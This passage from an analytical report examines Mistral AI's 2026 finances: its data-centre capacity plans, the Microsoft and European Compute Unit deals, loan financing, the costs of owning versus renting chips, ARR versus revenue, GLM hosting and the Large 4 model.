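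Many reports, including RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres* in the spring, give a target of 1 gigawatt by 2030. The best source is Mistral AI's announcement of 11 August, *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026), which gives the plan as "up to 1 GW of capacity by 2030". Most reports omit "up to", which makes the plan sound firmer than it is, because 400 megawatts would also fit that wording. Even if Mistral met its 2027 target on time, it would have to grow its capacity fivefold in three years to reach the full gigawatt.

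### Microsoft's commitment

Mistral will need customers for this capacity, and Microsoft is the largest it has announced. On 21 July 2026 the companies said that Microsoft would use part of Mistral's expanded capacity in Europe for AI development and its own cloud services. Microsoft (2026) calls this a "multibillion dollar commitment". Mistral is to install thousands of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after the ones at Bruyères-le-Châtel.

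Microsoft is buying a service from Mistral, though the headline of Dastin's Reuters report, *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, could suggest that it was investing in the company. Microsoft took no new stake in July and stayed out of the September round. Unless it has agreed to pay in advance, most of the money will reach Mistral only as Mistral delivers the service, after somebody else has paid for the chips.

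Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI, Signs Multi-Billion-Dollar Pact With Mistral* (2026) points out that neither company gave the contract's exact value or the amount of computing power. Mensch declined to give Dastin any specifics. BTW Media notes that the contract's length, the sites and the delivery schedule are also undisclosed. It isn't clear whether Microsoft has reserved capacity, which it would have to pay for even if it didn't use it, or has only agreed to spend a certain amount over time.

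A contract for "thousands" of chips could be worth "billions" of dollars. If Microsoft rented 10,000 chips around the clock for five years at $4.50 an hour each (all invented figures), it would pay about $2 billion. The chips might need 30 megawatts, more than half of the capacity Mistral has announced in France outside Fouju.

Dastin reported that Microsoft's customers would use Mistral's data centres in France, but the only named Mistral site due to have Vera Rubin chips is in Sweden. Either Mistral has an unannounced French site in mind, or it will install the chips at one of its known French sites. Mistral can't train its own models on capacity that Microsoft is using, so whether the build-out leads to better models depends partly on how much of the 200 megawatts Mistral has already promised to others.

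### European Compute Units

Three weeks after the Microsoft deal, Mistral announced a similar arrangement for smaller buyers. A company commits to buying capacity over several years, and Mistral converts the commitment into European Compute Units, which the company can spend on any Mistral Compute product. Mistral argues that an "anchor group" of buyers can support larger data centres than any of them could secure alone.

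The Next Web names five members of the group: ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the IT services company Capgemini, the shipping company CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts. They commit for around five years and can't leave early, according to an interview with Lacroix that The Next Web cites.

These are serious terms, because five years is a long purchase commitment in AI. But Mistral hasn't published the capacity, price or delivery dates, so outsiders can't tell whether the group has promised €50 million or €5 billion. The appearance of the five chief executives in the announcement doesn't indicate the amount either. If each of the five companies had committed €10 million a year, the five-year total would be €250 million, about a third of the March loan; at €100 million a year each, it would be €2.5 billion.

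Two of the five also have a financial interest in Mistral, ASML directly and Caisse des Dépôts through Bpifrance. This makes their orders weaker evidence of demand than orders from customers with no stake in the company, as The Next Web points out in ASML's case. A bank may not mind this, as long as the buyer has to pay.

Reports also differ on whether the buyers pay anything now. The Next Web describes the units as a forward sale of compute that doesn't exist yet, in which companies "commit money now". Mistral AI's announcement mentions only multi-year commitments. If the buyers pay in advance, Mistral can spend their money on chips and borrow less. If they pay on delivery, the commitments are useful mainly for helping Mistral get bank loans.

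### How a promise to buy helps Mistral borrow

Suppose Mistral wants to install €500 million of equipment and hopes to earn €150 million a year from it. Power, rent and repairs will cost €30 million a year. Mistral asks a bank for a five-year loan at 8%.

The bank starts with the income it can rely on. If Mistral has no contract, only a forecast of €150 million a year, a cautious bank might count half of it, €75 million. If Microsoft or another financially strong company has agreed to pay €150 million a year for five years whether or not it uses the equipment, the bank can count all of it.

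After subtracting the running costs, the bank leaves a safety margin, perhaps requiring €1.30 of remaining income for every €1 of interest and repayment. This determines the largest yearly payment it will accept, and therefore the size of the loan.

| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income the bank counts | €75 million | €150 million |
| Left after running costs | €45 million | €120 million |
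| Largest yearly loan payment | €35 million | €92 million |
| Loan | €138 million | €369 million |
| Money Mistral must find itself | €362 million | €131 million |

The equipment is the same in both columns, but the contract cuts the money Mistral has to provide by almost two thirds. Mistral could spend the difference on a second site or on researchers. The contract probably also lowers the interest rate, which would make the loan even larger.

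The lender then has to make sure it gets the income. Borrowers often set up a separate company for each project to own the chips, sign the customer contracts and take out the loan. Mistral Compute 9, the €1 company in the French gazette, may have been set up for something like this.

The March loan was a "limited recourse" financing, which Linklaters calls the first in Europe for AI chips. If the project fails, the banks can take the chips and the project's income but have only a limited claim on the rest of Mistral. This at least partly protects the €3 billion from the September round. How much depends on the guarantees Mistral signed. For example, a parent company often has to promise to finish the project even when it doesn't promise to repay the loan. Laurent notes that nobody has published the terms.

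Mistral announced the Microsoft contract and the European Compute Units four to five months after that loan, so in March the banks must have relied mostly on something else, such as Mistral's own need for training capacity, its existing customers or the resale value of the chips. The newer contracts can support the next loans. If Mistral announces one for Borlänge or another site, the size of that loan will be a clue to how much the contracts are worth.

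Some risk remains even when a customer has promised to buy the capacity. The customer usually doesn't have to pay until the capacity is ready, but the bank charges interest from the day it lends the money. In the example, a six-month delay would cost about €15 million in interest and €75 million in lost income. The ban on early exit matters because the bank would count only two years of payments if the customer could leave after two years.

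### Owning against renting

Mistral could have avoided most of this by continuing to rent. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews.AI's *Arthur Mensch*, Mensch said Mistral changed course because it had realised "how supply constrained the world would become on compute" and didn't want too many intermediaries between Nvidia and the people using the chips. A cloud company that runs short of capacity may serve its own products first, whereas an owner can decide how to divide capacity between training and customers.

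What Mistral owns is mostly chips, not buildings. Eclairion owns and runs the data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, according to BeBeez's *Mistral AI raises $830m in debt financing for data center in Paris* (2026), and EcoDataCenter will run the one in Sweden. It isn't clear that Mistral owns even the 18,000 older chips, because The Next Web says Scaleway hosts that cluster. If Scaleway owns them, Mistral has been renting its main training cluster from a French company instead of an American one. VentureBeat's statement that Mistral trains models in "its own data centers" is therefore best read loosely.

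Whether owning chips is cheaper than renting them depends mainly on how much of the time they are in use. Suppose, again with invented prices, that a chip costs its owner €18,000 a year, including interest, power and the fall in its value, and that renting a similar one costs €3 an hour. The owner pays the €18,000 however little the chip is used, so owning is cheaper only if the chip runs for more than 6,000 hours a year, or 68% of the time.

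| Share of the year in use | Yearly cost of renting | Yearly cost of owning | Gain or loss from owning 13,800 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €23,652 | €18,000 | Gain of €78 million |
| 68% | About €18,000 | €18,000 | About even |
| 40% | €10,512 | €18,000 | Loss of €103 million |

Training can keep chips busy day and night for weeks. Inference for European businesses is busiest in office hours and falls off at night, so a site used only for that could easily drop below the break-even point. Mistral can fill quiet hours with training or with cheaper jobs that aren't urgent. (The comparison is less stark for long rentals, because a customer who reserves a chip for a year usually pays for it even when it is idle.)

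Low use is a real danger for Mistral because most of its customers, according to its 11 August announcement, run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments. A company can therefore be a Mistral customer without using the chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Mistral has to persuade some of these customers to also use capacity that it runs, or find new customers. It has also started to host other developers' open models. If a contract with a buyer like Microsoft covers reserved capacity, the buyer takes on the risk of idle chips.

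Even busy chips lose value. Nvidia brings out a new generation roughly every year, and once customers can get more work done for the same money on newer chips, the rent for older ones falls. Suppose Mistral buys a chip and its share of the surrounding equipment for €60,000, borrowing €50,000 of that for five years at 8%. It pays the bank about €12,500 a year. The chip earns €25,000 after running costs in the first year, but then its earnings fall by 30% a year, to €17,500, €12,250, €8,575 and €6,000.

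From the third year, the chip no longer earns enough to cover the loan payment. Mistral can still pay if it has kept the surplus from the first two years, but not if it has already spent that money on newer chips. Over the five years, the chip earns about €69,300 and the bank receives about €62,600. Mistral put in €10,000 of its own money and gets back €6,700, so it loses €3,300 even though the chip was never idle.

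A five-year contract at a fixed €16,000 a year would bring in €80,000 and cover every payment. The customer would bear the chip's loss of value, paying €16,000 in the fifth year for a chip it could rent elsewhere for €6,000. Buyers of European Compute Units may have some protection against this, because they can switch between Mistral Compute's products as their needs change. If they can also move to newer chips at no extra cost, the risk returns to Mistral, which would still have to pay off the old ones. A company considering a contract and a bank lending against it should both ask whether it allows the customer to do this.

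## How much computing capacity €3 billion can pay for

Mistral hasn't published a budget for the €3 billion. Estimating how much computing capacity it would buy requires three numbers: the share spent on data centres, the debt Mistral adds to that share, and the cost per megawatt. Only the cost has good public evidence, so any estimate has to use several values for the other two.

### The cost of a megawatt

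The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that building an AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the power that servers and network equipment can draw, excluding cooling. At the exchange rate Landauro and Howcroft gave on the day of the round ($1 = €0.8603), that is €32.7 million per megawatt.

Servers and networking make up $26 billion of the $38 billion, and the building, land and utility works make up the other $12 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports percentages from the research firm Bernstein, with generators, transformers and backup power supplies at about 15% of the total and cooling at about 4%. The table applies those percentages to Epoch AI's total, so its lower rows are rough estimates.

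| Part | Cost per megawatt of IT power |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | €22.4 million |
| Main power equipment | €4.9 million |
| Cooling | €1.3 million |
| Building, land and everything else | €4.1 million |
| Total | €32.7 million |

Other estimates are higher. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn expects a cost of up to $47 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which Mistral plans to install in Sweden. Nvidia's chief executive gives an even higher estimate of $50 billion to $60 billion. Epoch AI uses one figure for all chip generations because it finds that chip cost per watt has hardly changed. If Foxconn is right, €32.7 million is too low for Mistral's next sites.

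The cost of the chips can be checked against Mistral's $830 million loan of March 2026, which comes to about $60,000 for each of the 13,800 chips. Each chip, with its share of the server, draws about 1.8 kilowatts. Epoch AI adds 14% for equipment outside the servers, so one megawatt can run about 490 chips. At $60,000 each, they would cost about $29 million, 13% more than Epoch AI's figure of $26 million.

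The loan may not match the price of the equipment, though. Gide, the law firm that advised Mistral, wrote that the loan "will contribute to funding" the purchase, which suggests that Mistral also used other money. If the loan covered 80% of the cost, the equipment cost about $75,000 a chip. But Linklaters described the loan as also paying for operation and maintenance, which would make the equipment cheaper than $60,000 a chip.

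Five companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power for Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). That is $10.6 million a megawatt, close to the general estimate of $12 million for the building. The developers may also have added their own money, which would make the full cost higher.

### Four ways to spend the round

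The capacity is the money spent divided by €32.7 million, or by €22.4 million if Mistral rents the building, as it does near Paris.

| Case | Total spent | New capacity, buildings included | Share of 200 MW | Share of 1 GW | New capacity in rented buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All €3 billion, no debt | €3 billion | 92 MW | 46% | 9% | 134 MW |
| Half, no debt | €1.5 billion | 46 MW | 23% | 5% | 67 MW |
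| Half, plus €2 of debt per €1 | €4.5 billion | 138 MW | 69% | 14% | 201 MW |
| Half, plus €3 of debt per €1 | €6 billion | 184 MW | 92% | 18% | 268 MW |

Half is a reasonable guess. Euronews reported that much of the money would go "into concrete rather than code", but Mistral AI also listed research, commercial growth and foreign expansion. ("Concrete" is a little misleading, since about two thirds of the cost of a data centre is servers and networking.)

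Mistral already has 44 megawatts installed or on the way near Paris. With those added to the figures in the table, it would pass 200 megawatts in the bottom row, or in either of the bottom two rows if it rented the buildings. The September money alone would not be enough. Reaching the full gigawatt would take another 956 megawatts, which would cost about €31 billion. Even if Mistral borrowed three quarters of that, it would need €7.8 billion of its own, or more than two and a half rounds the size of September's, spent entirely on data centres.

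The equity alone can buy 92 megawatts at most, but Mistral might be able to pay for more if it also borrows. Lenders have financed most of the cost of some AI projects. Epoch AI describes a $34.5 billion debt package for more than a gigawatt of chips that Anthropic will lease. Broadcom, which profits from sales of those chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. Investors wanted 8.5% on the remaining $4.5 billion, which has no such support and is repaid last.

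Mistral has no known supporter of this kind. A fixed contract with Microsoft could partly take its place. Without such a contract, it may be too optimistic to assume €2 or €3 of debt for each euro of equity.

Mistral would also have to repay the €4.5 billion borrowed in the bottom row, which would cost about €1.1 billion a year over five years at 8% interest. It could afford that only if customers were paying for most of the new capacity.

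### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the case where half the round goes to computing capacity, with €2 of debt added for each €1, which gives 138 megawatts. It then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Change | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Debt per €1 of equity | None, or €3 | 46 or 184 MW |
| Part of the round spent on capacity | A quarter, or three quarters | 69 or 206 MW |
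| Buildings | Rented instead of bought | 201 MW |
| Cost per gigawatt | $47 billion, or $60 billion | 111 or 87 MW |

How much computing capacity Mistral can build depends mostly on how much it borrows and how it divides the money, and it has disclosed neither. The most useful question for an investor to ask about the build-out is how much banks have agreed to lend.

Confusing the power that the AI chips draw with the power that the whole site draws can also distort the answer. Epoch AI estimates that for every 1,000 watts the chips draw, the complete servers draw about 1,530, all the IT equipment about 1,740 and the whole site about 2,440. Dividing 200 megawatts by 1,000 watts per chip gives 200,000 chips, but a site with a 200-megawatt supply could run only about 82,000.

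The cost per gigawatt has barely changed in a year, although the same confusion can make it appear to have fallen by 14%. The $44 billion in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) was per gigawatt of server power, while the newer $38 billion is per gigawatt of power for all IT equipment. Dividing the older figure by 1.14 to include the other equipment gives $38.6 billion. Per gigawatt of site power, the cost was about $30 billion both times.

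Mistral's 44 megawatts are IT power, but the company hasn't made clear whether its 200-megawatt target is too. The full 200 megawatts would cost about €6.5 billion if the target refers to IT power, or about €5.2 billion if it refers to site power.

Mensch told Euronews that the amount of compute Mistral owns would grow "around 100% in the next five years". Read literally, that means growing from 44 megawatts to only 88, which is incompatible with a plan for up to a gigawatt by 2030. He may have meant 100% a year, which would fit much better, or he may have meant the share of its computing that Mistral will own.

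### Running costs and rent

According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a gigawatt site costs about $0.9 billion a year to run, or roughly €0.8 million a megawatt. The 92 megawatts in the first case would cost about €71 million a year to run. If Mistral set aside five years of running costs from the €3 billion, it could build 82 megawatts instead of 92.

Electricity accounts for about two thirds of the running cost in Epoch AI's model, which assumes an American price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling that price would add around €0.5 million per megawatt to the full yearly cost of about $8.5 million (€7.3 million), which spreads the price of the equipment and buildings over their useful lives. The yearly cost depends far more on how long the chips last. It is about $13 million per megawatt if they have to be replaced after three years and $7 million if they last for seven.

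Renting a building reduces the upfront cost but adds rent every year. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about lifespans and returns, a landlord would need roughly €1.3 million a year per megawatt to recover the cost of the building, so renting space for the 201 megawatts in the table would cost about €270 million a year. Counting a leased site like Borlänge as if Mistral owned it leaves out the rent.

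Renting the chips as well costs even more. Anthropic agreed to pay the London company Nscale roughly $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026). That is about $16 million a year per megawatt, nearly twice Epoch AI's figure for owning. Newer chips, extra services or a different way of counting megawatts could explain part of the difference. At Nscale's price, Mistral's €3 billion would rent 36 megawatts for six years or 214 megawatts for one year. The one-year rental would take Mistral past its 2027 target, but after that year it would have spent the money and lost the capacity.

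### The price of a large training run

Published estimates of training costs often cover only the final run, the one that produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $500 million in total on its final runs in 2024. *The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, uses Epoch AI's data and puts the most expensive single run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars too. So $500 million, or €430 million, is a fair round figure for one very large run, and €3 billion would pay for about seven.

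But a company also needs computing capacity to work out what to train. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only a tenth of that went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, models it never released and other research. Denain and Wu found that final runs took about 12% of such spending at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. At these ratios, a €430 million run would mean a total computing bill of €1.9 billion to €4.5 billion. Mistral might manage with fewer experiments by learning from other developers' published work, as MiniMax may have done, though three companies are too few to establish a pattern. Mistral would also have to pay salaries, and Epoch AI earlier estimated that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing leading models.

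Mistral's past runs were probably much cheaper. If Large 3 took three months on its 3,000 chips (the real time isn't public), the final run cost between $10 million and $19 million at the $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour that Denain and Wu use. Mistral could repeat a run of that size many times without new investors. It needs the €3 billion if it wants to train on the scale of the largest American companies.

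If Mistral does a €430 million run on chips it owns, it doesn't spend that money again, because it has already paid for the chips. Adding the price of the run to the price of the site that houses them would count the same chips twice. The run does use time that Mistral could have sold to customers. At €3 an hour per chip, €430 million buys about 143 million chip-hours. The 13,800 chips from the March loan would take 14 months to supply those hours, and the roughly 45,000 chips in a new 92-megawatt site would take less than five.

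Mistral will not have all of that computing time to itself. According to Gide's notice, Nvidia will have access to capacity at Bruyères-le-Châtel, but the notice does not state how much. Nvidia, which supplies the site and has invested in Mistral, therefore also appears to be a user of the site's computing.

### Anthropic's commitments

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from the company's updated stock-market filing of 2 November that Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending. Nearly all of it is for computing and infrastructure. The total is about 257 times Mistral's September round.

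The ratio is correct but compares one payment with contracts that run for almost twenty years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) breaks the total down. About half falls due by 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. About $213.8 billion is for arrangements that Anthropic may be able to end, or that won't start until certain conditions are met. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of likely payments. Dividing $895 billion by $38 billion a gigawatt would also be wrong, because much of the money is rent and other payments for capacity that Anthropic won't own.

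A fairer comparison is with the $69.8 billion Anthropic has due in the year after 30 September 2026, which is twenty times Mistral's round. Anthropic spent close to $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, by Epoch AI's count, so the whole round would have covered about a month of that spending.

Despite its size, Anthropic pays high prices for computing capacity bought at short notice. Nolan reported that the company blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on short-term computing, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. If Mistral's own sites open late, it may have to buy in the same market, and the €3 billion would then pay for less capacity than the tables show.

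## Whether Mistral's revenue supports the price

How soon Mistral needs more money after this round depends largely on how much its customers pay. Mistral and the press usually report annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription and contract income scaled up to a year. A fast-growing company's ARR is much higher than the revenue it has earned.

### How ARR differs from revenue

Suppose a start-up has one customer in January, who pays €100,000 a month, and gains another such customer every month. By December its 12 customers pay €1.2 million a month, so its ARR is €14.4 million. But its revenue for the year is only €7.8 million. If the customers stay, ARR is a fair guide to next year's revenue, but it can be far from what the company took in this year.

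No accounting standard defines ARR, so companies have a lot of freedom in calculating it. If the start-up also earned €2 million from a one-off project in December, that money shouldn't count, because it won't recur. But multiplying all of December's income by 12 would include it and give an "ARR" of €38.4 million.

Income that depends on use is harder to classify. Mistral charges many developers by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word, and a developer who used many tokens in November may use far fewer in December. Some companies also count contracts they have signed but not yet started to deliver. Mistral doesn't seem to have published its method.

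### From $20 million to a target of $1 billion

Mistral's ARR reportedly grew from about $20 million in early 2025 to more than $400 million in February 2026. In September, Bergqvist told Landauro and Howcroft that the company was on track for $1 billion by the end of the year. No newer figure seems to have appeared by early December.

To reach the target, Mistral's ARR has to grow by roughly 10% a month, compared with 25% before. But Mistral now has to add about $60 million of ARR every month, twice its monthly average in the year to February. Steady growth would have put ARR at about $760 million when Bergqvist spoke, but he didn't give the current figure. He may also have been counting on a large contract due to start before the end of the year. For example, Microsoft's purchase of computing capacity could supply much of the missing amount if Mistral includes it in ARR.

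Mensch described the target differently in May, when he testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he said Mistral was aiming for 1 billion in "revenus" by the end of the year. He didn't give a currency (€1 billion would be about $1.16 billion) or say whether he meant ARR or revenue earned during 2026.

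If Mistral's ARR was about $350 million at the start of 2026 and grows steadily to $1 billion at the end, its revenue for the year will be only about $620 million (€530 million). The pre-money valuation of €18 billion is 21 times the target ARR but 34 times that revenue.

### What filed accounts would show

Audited accounts would be better evidence than any of these figures. A French company of Mistral's size has to file annual accounts, normally within about seven months of the end of its financial year, so its 2025 accounts should be due by now. Press reports on the round don't seem to quote revenue or losses from them.

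Mistral's 2025 accounts will probably show much less revenue than the $400 million ARR reported for February 2026, but both figures could be right. If ARR grew at a constant percentage rate from $20 million to $350 million during 2025, revenue for the year was about $115 million, or roughly €100 million. If the accounts cover only the French parent company, they may also leave out sales by its foreign subsidiaries.

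Mistral's loss in 2026 is probably large. Mensch told the inquiry that the company was spending 1 billion on research and development this year, again without giving a currency. If Mistral earns €530 million and keeps half of it after the direct costs of serving customers, it has €265 million to put towards that research. The shortfall is about €600 million if he meant dollars and €735 million if he meant euros, before Mistral pays its sales staff. (The accounts could show a smaller loss if part of the research budget goes on chips, because companies spread the cost of equipment over several years.)

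Arnaud Saint-Martin, a member of the inquiry, asked Mensch whether Mistral's finances were sustainable and how the company would protect itself if the AI market collapsed. Mensch did not answer either point, though he did answer the other parts of the question, about data workers and political bias.

### Four kinds of income

Customers who run Mistral's models on their own hardware pay an annual licence fee, and often pay extra for engineers to adapt the software to their work. Customers who use Mistral's servers pay per token for models, or by time and storage for other computing. Mensch gave the example of a model that costs €1 per million tokens read and €3 per million written. Sacra's *Mistral* also lists consumer subscriptions, but Mensch told the inquiry that the consumer business was not significant.

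An investor should pay different prices for these kinds of income because they differ in how much money they leave Mistral and how much equipment they need. Mensch's example for hosted models was a one-gigawatt site that costs $50 billion over five years, or $10 billion a year, and brings in $20 billion a year. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, is 50%. He was illustrating a large, well-run site, and Mistral has not reported such a result. If the same site sold only 70% as much, revenue would be $14 billion and the margin would fall to 29%.

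The hosted-model row below uses his figures. The margins in the other rows are invented, though Mensch told the inquiry that ordinary hosting, such as databases and virtual machines, has very low margins.

| €100 million a year from | Left after direct costs | Equipment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | €80 million | Almost none |
| Engineering work | €30 million | Almost none |
| Hosted models | €50 million | €250 million |
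| Plain rented capacity | €25 million | €375 million |

Suppose Mistral reaches €1 billion of yearly revenue. If 60% comes from licences and 20% each from engineering and hosted models, it keeps €640 million and needs €500 million of equipment. If 40% comes from renting out plain computing capacity and 20% from each of the other three, it keeps €420 million and needs €2 billion of equipment. In the first case, Mistral could pay for much more research and would have to raise far less money.

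The table doesn't show that licence income is less secure than income from reserved capacity. A customer can switch to another downloadable model when its licence expires, while a buyer that has reserved capacity for five years has to keep paying. Licence income also depends on Mistral releasing better models, and the gross margin excludes the cost of training them.

Mistral hasn't said how much of its income comes from each of the four kinds. This omission matters at least as much as the missing definition of ARR, and an investor with access to the company should ask about it first.

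### Who the customers are

Bergqvist's figure of more than 125 customers, as Landauro and Howcroft reported it, does not seem to cover all of Mistral's customers. In its own announcement, Mistral AI counted "125+ global enterprises" that it supports in "mission-critical" uses of AI, among them Airbus, ASML and HSBC. That probably leaves out small developers who pay by the token, and perhaps public bodies, so it would be a mistake to divide $1 billion by 125 and conclude that the average customer brings in $8 million.

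The figure suggests that Mistral sells to many large organisations, which is hard for a three-year-old company. It doesn't show how much each one pays or how many have renewed. If ARR was $760 million in September and ten customers paid $50 million each, all the others together paid $260 million, and losing two of the ten would cut ARR by more than a tenth. Some of the named customers, such as ASML and BNP Paribas, also own shares in Mistral.

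Customer names can mislead in the same way. At a summit in Paris on 28 May, Mistral presented partnerships with the energy company EDF, the carmaker BMW and Airbus within a day, but ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* found few financial details. Evidence of use is more helpful. Rodolphe Saadé, head of the shipping company CMA CGM, says in Mistral's August announcement that deployment is under way among thousands of employees. Mensch told the inquiry that some customers, whom he didn't name, had gained 50 million from a single use because their machines worked better.

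According to Mensch, about 30% of Mistral's revenue in May came from France and 75% from Europe as a whole. Bergqvist has since described particularly strong growth in Asia and North America. Speaking from memory, Mensch said public bodies provided about 20% of software revenue, with French bodies accounting for half of that. This is less than one might expect for a company so closely associated with the French state, and it limits how much official support can add, since doubling French public orders would raise software revenue by only about 10%.

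Such an increase may be coming. *La Machine #88* (O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand) reports that the French budget minister, David Amiel, confirmed in August that the government would hire only "sovereign" AI providers such as Mistral. After hackers broke into the tax authority's systems, the state also decided to place Mistral engineers in ministries. But *Après le piratage des impôts, des ingénieurs de Mistral vont s'installer* (Bada, 2026) notes that civil servants prefer ChatGPT. If Mistral charges by the token, low use by staff would limit what it earns from government contracts.

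### The August platform and GLM-5.2

On 11 August Mistral added several services for customers who want it to run the models for them. They can now choose whether Mistral processes their requests in Europe or the United States, although it allows limited transfers to subcontractors outside the chosen region. Under a new Priority Tier, which was still in preview, Mistral guarantees that the service will be available for an agreed share of the time. Larger buyers can reserve capacity for several years through European Compute Units.

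To keep this promise at busy times, Mistral has to keep some chips spare when demand is lower. If the site in Mensch's example held back a fifth of its capacity without being able to charge extra, its margin would fall from 50% to about 38%. The guarantee therefore makes business sense only if customers pay noticeably more for it.

The change that attracted the most attention was Mistral's decision to host models from other developers, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mistral runs the downloaded weights on its own servers, so customers can use the model without sending their requests to Z.ai. Mistral's *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026) describes it as a model for coding and "agentic" work, in which software carries out tasks with many steps, and states that Mistral hasn't modified it.

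Mistral has continued to offer newer versions of GLM. It retired version 5.2 on 29 September in favour of 5.3, and offered GLM-5.4 on 2 December, the day it was released. Mistral charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for the newest version, which it sells on demand, through committed usage or on dedicated capacity.

Hosting Z.ai's GLM may be quite profitable for Mistral at first, because Z.ai has paid for the training. But other hosting companies can run the same weights, so Mistral has to compete on price, reliability and location. Kitson (2026), in *Mistral to host external models, GLM first*, says Mistral is broadening from "purely a model maker" to an infrastructure supplier.

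### Is Mistral becoming a hosting and consulting firm?

Pierre-Louis Biojout has argued in Journal du Net that Mistral does not earn its money mainly from its own models. If he is right, the table of margins suggests that its revenue should be valued lower than that of a company that does. Mensch replies that customers need Mistral to keep training its models.

He gave some of the reasons to the inquiry in May. Mistral makes cheap, small models for its customers by distillation, which means training them on the output of a larger model. He said Mistral trains the large models itself because that is the only way to know what is in them and control them. A sceptic could answer that Mistral now sells access to a large model it neither trained nor changed, and that some customers evidently don't mind.

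Mistral's hiring is evidence both for and against the consulting part of Biojout's description. The company started with about 15 people, mostly researchers, and had about 1,000 employees by May. There is no public breakdown of their jobs, but the engineers going into French ministries are doing something close to consulting. Large consultancies typically earn well under €200,000 per employee, so even if half of Mistral's staff did nothing but client work at that rate, they would bring in only €100 million a year. Many employees may spend their days consulting, but that work can't bring in most of the revenue if Mistral gets anywhere near its $1 billion target.

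Hosting is harder to dismiss, because one contract for thousands of chips can bring in more revenue than hundreds of engineers can. It also requires different skills. FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d'euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) points out that an infrastructure company has to find land, secure electricity and replace its chips before they are too old, none of which a research laboratory normally does.

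The spending figures support Mensch's account. A firm that had given up on its own models would not spend 1 billion a year on research and development. If Mistral's 1,000 employees cost €200,000 each, its payroll is €200 million, so most of the research budget must go on something else, presumably computing. Mensch also told the inquiry that training takes tens of megawatts, which is a large part of the 44 megawatts Mistral has near Paris. But chips bought for research can later serve customers, so the research budget may partly pay for a hosting business.

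Mistral's products also partly support the view that it is more than a hosting firm. On 6 October it previewed Large 4, its largest model so far, with a trillion parameters. A pure hosting firm would have no reason to train it. But for coding, which Mensch named in May as the leading use of AI, Mistral now sells a competitor's model, GLM-5.4, alongside Large 4.

O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand don't see this as a retreat. They expect businesses to use several models, with an expensive one for difficult planning and cheaper ones for routine steps, and think Mistral could do well by running them all. This is plausible and fits Mensch's stated strategy of starting with high-margin AI and adding the cheaper cloud services once the company is big enough. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA, pas seulement dans les discours* (2026) is also favourable but warns that Mistral has to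 make research, infrastructure and applications work together without taking on all the constraints of each.

On this evidence, Biojout is probably right about where much of the new revenue will come from, but wrong if he means that Mistral has stopped being a model developer. The most useful figure would be the share of paid tokens on Mistral's servers that come from its own models. Hosting gives Mistral another way to earn money from its research if customers mostly choose Large 4, but if they mostly choose GLM, Mistral is paying for research that its hosting customers don't need.

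## Whether Mistral's models justify the investment

Mistral plans to spend part of the €3 billion on frontier research. It previewed Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026, four weeks after announcing the round, and released the weights on 29 October. The model is good evidence of what Mistral's researchers could do before the new money arrived, but much weaker evidence of what they will do with it.

### What Large 4 is and when Mistral trained it

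Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), which takes its title from Mistral's nickname for the model, describes how this works. Much of the model consists of 128 parts called experts. A small component called a router sends each token to four of them. Another expert handles every token, and the rest are not used for that token.

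This makes the model much cheaper to run. Large 4 needs about 98 billion operations per token, instead of the 2.1 trillion it would need if it used all its parameters. It has 56% more parameters than Large 3 but does only about 20% more arithmetic per token. It doesn't save memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them must stay loaded. The standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and a compressed version needs four GB300s, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026).

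Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its European data centres. The training took about two months, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), so it must have started by early August, a month before the round. Mistral trained the model for three more weeks between the preview and the release, but the base model was already finished.

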